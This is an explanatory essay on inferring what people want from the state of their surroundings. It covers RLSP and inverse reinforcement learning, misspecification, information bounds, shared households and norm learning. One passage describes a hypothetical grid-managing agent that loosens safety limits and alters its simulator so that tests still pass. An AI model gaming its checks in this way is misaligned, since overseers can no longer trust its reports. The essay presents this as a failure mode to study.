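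The declared limits are normative assumptions expressed as numbers. They can rule out the possibility that Alice always chooses the worst action, because she would then fall far short of optimal behavior. But they don't rule out a constant reward, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody falls short under it. If the data cover only one person, the limits also allow a reward for doing whatever she does. Designers can exclude that reward by allowing only a few features, which is how Deep RLSP avoided a reward for one exact state.

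The usual assumptions are good enough in some settings. The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe produced better routes even though many other rewards would have fitted the same trips. It is fairly safe to assume that most travellers are trying to get somewhere without too much trouble, but people's reasons for leaving things where they are in a living room vary a lot more.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

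Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct model of Alice does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible behaviour in the same order. At 0.5, the two rewards have very little in common.

For the standard models of behaviour, any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, can produce an inferred reward that is 0.5 or more away from the truth. For Boltzmann-rational people, even a tiny error in the observer's estimate of how often they take each action can produce a difference close to 1.

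The odd reward for breaking vases shows how this happens. At a discount rate of 0.9, it is equivalent to indifference, so an observer that assumes this rate might infer it when Alice doesn't care about vases. But if her real discount rate is 0.91, the later gains outweigh the initial loss, and breaking the vase is worth +0.56. At 0.99 it is worth +45, and a robot acting on this reward would look for vases to break. Multiplying $\Phi$ by 100 makes all these numbers 100 times as large, so even a tiny error in the discount rate can have a large effect if $\Phi$ is large enough.

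This is a worst case, and an observer that considers only state-based rewards with a few features couldn't infer that reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of these problems, if the candidates still include the true reward.

If the observer knows exactly how often Alice takes each action but has the wrong value for $\beta$, it infers a reward that is too large or too small by a constant factor. This error is harmless if the reward is judged only by how it ranks behaviour, because the ranking stays the same. But it can matter when a robot adds the inferred reward to a task reward, as RLSP does. If the weight on broken vases is half what it should be, the robot may take a short cut that breaks them.

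Rohin Shah gives the example of a household robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. It finds a dusty vase and concludes that Alice wants it dusty. Suppose wiping the vase lowers her utility by 1, and a dusty vase would raise it by 5 if she likes dust. If the robot knew that vases get dusty unless someone wipes them, it would calculate that a dusty vase is only about 1.4 times as likely if she likes dust as if she is indifferent. If it believes that somebody must have put the dust there, lowering their utility by 3, the ratio is about 19. The robot would take the dust on every shelf in the house as further evidence, and might start spreading dust on clean vases.

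Shah isn't too worried about errors of this kind. The dynamics are facts about the world and don't depend on anyone's values, so powerful AI systems should come to understand them well. A robot could find out where dust comes from by observing an empty room.

If Alice is about to move house, RLSP could mistake the packing boxes in her living room for something she wants there, and better knowledge of physics wouldn't prevent this. Shah says there was no good reason to assume that her plan ends when the robot arrives. The researchers had taken this assumption from maximum causal entropy IRL, where it makes more sense because the observer sees whole demonstrations. They noticed the problem only when they were nearly finished.

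If the model allowed for unfinished plans, another day of watching would probably reveal why Alice had packed. More observation can therefore correct the mistake about dust and, with a better model, the mistake about boxes. But it can't show whether she chooses well or badly, because both assumptions lead to the same predictions.

### People who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two kinds of learner, one of which is a no-regret learner, whose choices may be poor at first but whose average shortfall from the best choices shrinks over time. An observer can do about as well as this learner by assuming that the best action in each state is whatever the learner last did there. The paper proves that no method is guaranteed to recover anything more about the learner's preferences.

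Suppose someone always puts her sofa by the window. She may love having it there, or she may not care where it goes. An observer learns where to put the sofa but not whether she would object to finding it in front of the door.

The other kind of learner is Boltzmann-rational and gradually improves her estimates of what each option is worth. She keeps making mistakes, and an observer can recover her whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting her choices. If she puts the sofa by the window 70% of the time, against the wall 20% and in front of the door 10%, and $\beta$ is 1, then the window is worth $\ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 1.25$ more than the wall, and the wall is worth $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.69$ more than the door. Her early choices distort the observer's estimates, but if she learns fast enough, the average error shrinks towards zero.

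The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option, and the limit on the error is inversely proportional to how often she chooses the rarest one. If she puts the sofa in front of the door once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10, the limit is 100 times as high. People seldom choose what they most object to, so the guarantee is weakest for those preferences.

### How much information a safe reward needs

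Even with good assumptions, observation will usually leave some uncertainty about what people want. How much this matters depends on how hard the robot tries to maximise the inferred reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers the extreme case of an agent that learns everything about its environment and then does whatever is best according to a fixed reward $\hat r$. People's true reward is $r^*$. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent can meet a chosen safety threshold $V^\dagger$ only if

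$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $I(r^*; \hat r)$ is the amount of information, in bits, that the agent's reward contains about the true reward, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the average result of maximising a reward that has nothing to do with what people want. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$, and it grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. A capable agent's chance of bringing about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in, is at most $p$. If most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, the reward has to identify about $1/p$ safe ones for the agent to have a good chance of reaching one.

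With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the reward must contain about four million bits of information about what people want. The paper's own estimate for an agent that writes and runs software is far higher. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the reward might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

A room contains much less information. In the three-trip example, the robot went from 50% to 95% sure that Alice cares about the vase, a gain of about 0.7 bits. A thousand independent objects with equally good evidence would provide about 700 bits.

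The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because learning from the observed world breaks the paper's assumptions. The bound treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, so evidence that Alice minds one broken vase wouldn't help predict whether she minds another. A method that learns a weight on broken vases, however, applies it to all of them. The paper extends the bound to groups of outcomes with the same value, but evidence about one group still provides no information about another.

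The bound also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what the agent can attain, and that designers fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment. RLSP breaks both assumptions because it infers the reward from an environment that people have already shaped. The paper itself suggests that an agent could do better by using the environment to learn what people want, as well as by receiving feedback and asking questions.

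The bound is therefore a reason not to have a very capable agent permanently maximise a reward inferred from a room, rather than proof that such a reward is unsafe. The paper gives the example of a software agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can usually correct such a failure once they identify it, but there are too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance.

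A robot needs much less information to avoid a few known harms. Suppose it knows only that breaking a vase is as bad as walking somewhere between 2.5 and 7 extra steps. It can safely take a two-step detour around the vase, because the detour is worthwhile at every value in that range. The exact value matters only for detours of between 2.5 and 7 steps, and the robot could ask Alice about those.

The paper also proves that an agent with limited optimisation power can benefit from very little information. This agent starts from the best behaviour possible without knowing anything about the environment or people's wishes, and it incurs a penalty for departing from it. Under a mild condition, some combination of reward and penalty strength gives better results on average than the starting behaviour, however few bits the designers can supply. The proof doesn't show how to find the right strength,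 and designers of impact penalties have the same difficulty choosing $\lambda$.

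## Where the observed world does not reflect what people want

An observer could know exactly how Alice makes choices and still misjudge what she wants, because a room reflects her preferences only to the extent that her choices shaped it. RLSP depends on the claim by Shah and colleagues that people have already optimised their surroundings. That is plausible for the vase in Alice's living room, but less so for the air she breathes, the traffic outside her window or the carpet her landlord chose.

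### Things that nobody arranged

The air would contain oxygen whether or not Alice cared about breathing, so its presence is no evidence of what she wants. The same is true of an intact vase that isn't on any route. A longer planning horizon wouldn't help, because her caring and her not caring stay equally likely no matter how many years she has been breathing.

Rohin Shah has pointed out that the atmosphere suits people because evolution adapted them to their environment. An observer that ignored this could even infer the opposite of what people want. For example, human activity adds carbon dioxide to the air, so RLSP might infer that people want more of it.

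Quasars, the extremely bright centres of some distant galaxies, are a more extreme case. Nobody could change a quasar even if they wanted to, so nothing people do shows how they feel about quasars. Perhaps people have no strong feelings about them, though Shah isn't sure.

A household robot can't do much to either. Shah and colleagues expect such cases to matter more for more capable AI systems, which might be able to change things that people never could. If such a system gave oxygen a weight of zero, it would treat oxygen as the robot treated the far-away vase.

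Impact penalties handle the oxygen case better than preference inference does. The oxygen would still be there if the agent did nothing, so an agent with an inaction baseline incurs a penalty for removing it, regardless of why it was there. A pretrained model has presumably also learned from text that people need to breathe. The oxygen case is therefore a good reason not to rely on RLSP alone, but a weaker objection to using it with other methods.

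### States that people put up with

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to infer from the room how clean he would like it to be.

Suppose the mess bothers Bob by 3, and tidying up would take an evening, which is worth 5 to him because he works two jobs. If he is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, he leaves the mess 88% of the time. He would leave it 99% of the time if he didn't mind it at all, so the mess is almost no evidence about whether he minds. But an observer that thinks his evening is worth only 1 would expect him to leave the mess 12% of the time if he minds and 73% if he doesn't. It would treat the mess as 6-to-1 evidence that he doesn't mind.

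The observer therefore has to know which changes are possible and how much of Bob's time and money they would take. A photograph of his room doesn't show his working hours. Even knowing all this would only keep the observer from wrongly concluding that Bob doesn't mind the mess; it wouldn't reveal that he would like a tidier room. To learn that, the observer would have to see Bob when his time is worth less to him. Suppose an evening is worth only 1 to him on holiday. He is then about three times as likely to tidy up if he minds the mess as he is if he doesn't.

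People also lack the time to think everything through. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends modelling people as making sensible use of limited thinking power, and giving more weight to decisions they deliberated over for longer. A jacket Bob dropped on a chair would then be weaker evidence of what he wants than a desk he spent a month choosing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think modelling people this way might also avoid the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found when they looked for the simplest explanation of behaviour. But the observer would have to estimate how long Bob thought about each thing, and the room contains few clues about that.

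### Outcomes that nobody wants

Even people with plenty of time can end up in a situation that none of them would choose. Suppose four flatmates each use one set of dishes at dinner. Whoever washes a set loses 2 in effort, and every flatmate loses 1 for each set left in the sink. The table shows one flatmate's total loss.

| Her choice | The other three leave their dishes | The other three wash up |
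|---|---|---|
| Leaves her dishes | 4 | 1 |
| Washes up | 5 | 2 |

Each person loses 1 less by leaving her dishes unwashed, whatever the others do. So the sink fills up and each of them loses 4, when each would have lost only 2 if they had all washed up. A full sink is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own choice.

An observer using RLSP would explain the full sink as the work of one person. A dirty set bothers the household by 4 in total, so suppose the observer considers two possibilities, that this person minds each set by 4 or that she doesn't mind at all. She would leave a set unwashed 12% of the time if she minded and 88% of the time if she didn't, so four unwashed sets are about 3,000 times as likely if she doesn't mind. The observer would be almost certain that nobody objects to a dirty kitchen, although all four flatmates do. A robot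 that cooked for them might then leave its own dirty pans in the sink.

The mistake comes from treating the household as one person. Ordinary IRL has a similar problem. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) notes that it assumes the other agents in the environment are passive. An observer that modelled the flatmates separately would realise that each considers only her own annoyance. A flatmate who minds each set of dishes by 1 would then leave hers 73% of the time. A full sink is only about twice as likely if the flatmates are indifferent as it is if they mind this much, so the observer would still be unsure.

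Researchers who study several agents often assume that the agents' behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a single equilibrium often fails to reveal important properties of the game. In the kitchen, each flatmate's best choice is to leave the dishes if a dirty set bothers her by less than 2. But if each set bothers them by more than 0.5, they would all be better off if everyone washed up. An observer who sees only the dirty dishes therefore can't tell whether the flatmates are content or would all welcome a rota.

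To deal with this, Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy-regularised games, in which players also gain from keeping their choices random. These games have only one equilibrium, and the frequency of each choice becomes informative about what players want, as it is for a Boltzmann-rational person. An observer could distinguish flatmates who wash up 27% of the time from indifferent ones, who do so 12% of the time, but would need to watch over many evenings.

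*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) instead infers one person's reward at a time, using a model of how she reasons about the others. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that a system with access to everyone's rewards could coordinate people to benefit the whole group. In this flat, that might mean proposing the rota.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates agents that eat apples from common fields. The apples grow back more slowly where few are left and as the nearby river gets dirtier. The share of fields that dried out rose quickly without shared rules about harvesting and cleaning, but stayed low with them, and the agents with rules earned more reward overall. An observer who saw only the dry fields might conclude that nobody cared whether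 the apples grew back.

### Whose preferences the arrangement reflects

The flatmates all had the same influence over the kitchen, but people often don't. Suppose Alice owns her house and Ben rents a room from her. A large television in the living room is worth 1 to Alice and $-3$ to Ben. Alice decides what goes in the living room, so the television stays.

One way to combine their preferences is a weighted sum. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the economist John Harsanyi proved that an AI system has to use one if it and all the people involved follow the axioms of expected utility theory, and if it prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does:

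$$U(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is the value of outcome $x$ to person $i$. The theorem doesn't determine the weights $w_i$. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, and with equal weights Alice and Ben would be better off overall without the television. An observer that assumes one decision-maker with combined preferences can explain why the television is there only by giving Alice more than three-quarters of the weight. If Ben then asked the robot to move the television, doing so would lower the inferred reward.

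An observer could partly correct for this by considering who controls what. Ben's own room is better evidence of his preferences than the living room. If he has no screen in his room and goes out whenever the television is on, he probably dislikes television.

Designers could also give more weight to the people with the most at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several such rules, including one that gives all the weight to whoever objects most strongly when people disagree significantly. Under that rule, the system would remove the television, but it would first need evidence that Ben objects, and the living room doesn't provide any. Asking people helps only if designers ask the right people and give weight to their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most of the people who rate a model's output are insensitive to some form of discrimination, an average of their ratings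 won't reflect the harm.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

After a few years, Ben may no longer want to sit in the living room. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A robot that always finds Ben in his bedroom would infer that he likes it there, and by then it might be right. It is less clear whether the robot should treat this as a preference to satisfy or as a result of Ben having had no choice.

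Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several ways preferences change. When they change because people learn new facts or think more carefully, a system can try to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This would help if Ben stays away only because he wrongly believes that Alice would refuse to move the television. It wouldn't help if his tastes have changed, since his new preferences are no better informed than his old ones. A system could try to balance the wishes of his past, present and future selves, but someone would have to decide how much each counts.

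A system that satisfies current preferences can also help create them. Suppose Alice would like her house to be at 21 °C, but the heating has always kept it at 17 °C, and a robot learns to keep it there. If her ideal temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the actual one each month, her ideal will be about 18.1 °C after a year. The robot would then find her fairly satisfied, partly because it had kept the house at 17 °C.

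*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences through interaction as well as revealing them, so a system aligned with their preferences at one moment may misrepresent what they value in the longer term. The paper adds that if success is measured only by whether preferences are satisfied, a system that respects people's choices can't be distinguished from one that has changed what they want.

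Other methods share RLSP's bias towards the status quo. Constraint learners can forbid things just because nobody does them, and video models like VIPER's reward whatever usually happens in their training videos. If nobody in a building can afford to install a ramp, none of these methods would infer that someone there wants one.

Pretrained models have an advantage here because people write about what they dislike and would change. A driver's complaint about a traffic jam shows that the driver didn't want it, which can't be learned from a photograph showing only that people drove. Still, text reflects the views its writers held when they wrote it.

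### Permission and ownership

An observer can also miss an objection when a room looks exactly as its owner would like. Suppose a teenager comes home to a tidy bedroom. She may have tidied it that morning, or her father may have gone through her drawers while she was at school. A photograph of the room would look the same in both cases, but she would object strongly to her father going through her drawers.

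As with the missing heirloom, a reward that depends only on the current state can't distinguish between the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that ordinary reward functions can't easily express preferences that extend over time, such as a wish to keep a promise, unless each state includes the relevant history. They suggest using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order in which things must happen.

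Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use such rules in their simulation, where norms classify an agent's whole history of behaviour as compliant or not. For example, a cleaner who finds that the river is more than 30% polluted has to clean it within the next 20 steps. A household could have a similar rule that anyone who borrows a book has to return it within a month. But to apply this rule, an observer needs to have seen someone borrow the book. To learn whether the father had permission, it would need to have heard him ask.

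Ownership is often invisible too. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's world, markings show which agent each area belongs to without physically keeping others out, but few homes have such markings. An AI judge that lets a robot throw away a ring should at least be able to recognise that rings are valuable, but it can't tell from an image that a chipped mug belonged to Alice's grandmother.

If Alice always washes that mug by hand, watching her for longer would help show that it matters to her, because washing by hand takes effort. But if the mug has been in a box in the attic for ten years, her behaviour provides almost no evidence of whether it matters. Someone who clears attics for a living wouldn't know either, but would ask Alice before throwing the mug away.

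### Norms in place of preferences

The person clearing the attic follows a norm that comes with the job and doesn't have to infer how Alice feels about each object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should do the same. They criticise the "preferentist" approach, which treats human values as preferences, infers them from what people choose or say, and tries to satisfy them. This approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most relied heavily on preferences without defining values.

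Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor target because people construct them from deeper values and reasons, and because they change with time and context. Sometimes people neither prefer one of two options nor consider them equally good, as when someone can't compare staying in a democracy at risk of poverty with moving to a richer country without political freedom. They would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. They argue that developers already do something similar when they ask people to rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, because the raters are applying a standard, not reporting what they would enjoy.

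This approach works well for objections people haven't stated. A rule against throwing things away without asking would protect the mug, the ring and a bundle of old letters, even if the robot couldn't tell which of them Alice cared about. A system also has fewer rules to learn than preferences.

A preferentist could reply that Alice wants her robot to follow this rule because it protects things she cares about, so the rule is part of her preferences. These could be the preferences she would have if she were better informed, and could include her concern for other people and for social norms. Rules also need interpreting. The robot shouldn't wake Alice at night to ask about a used teabag, but to work that out it needs to know roughly how much she minds losing a teabag and how much she minds being woken. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant has to learn what its user prefers, but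 disagree with preferentists about whether satisfying those preferences should be the system's ultimate aim.

Both views would lead to much the same behaviour in Alice's attic, but they could differ in Ben's case. If he has really stopped wanting to use the living room, a preferentist system has no such preference to satisfy, but a negotiated standard could still give lodgers a say over shared rooms.

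A system could try to learn norms by watching people, and Rohin Shah has suggested that the state of the world could help AI systems learn to behave normally in human society. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether a new agent could learn norms by observing three experienced agents, which followed five of 68 possible norms. The new agent assumed that the others shared a set of norms while pursuing their own interests, so it treated behaviour that seemed to go against an agent's interests as evidence of a norm.

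After 300 steps, the new agent had learned 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones, such as rules to clean the river at different levels of pollution. Others prohibited things that never happened. For example, the agent concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

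The opposite mistake resembled the one about Bob's messy room. Farmers were obliged to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. The new agent was only 40% confident on average that this obligation existed, because it often mistook a norm that was hard to follow for one that didn't exist.

In another experiment, three agents started with no established norms and gradually converged on some by watching each other. Many of these norms served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this was probably because the agents had a built-in aversion to breaking norms. The same aversion can keep harmful norms in place. A robot that copied a household's norms could therefore preserve a rule that nobody likes, such as one that keeps Ben out of the living room. The household could drop the rule if it negotiated its norms, but only if Ben could speak up.
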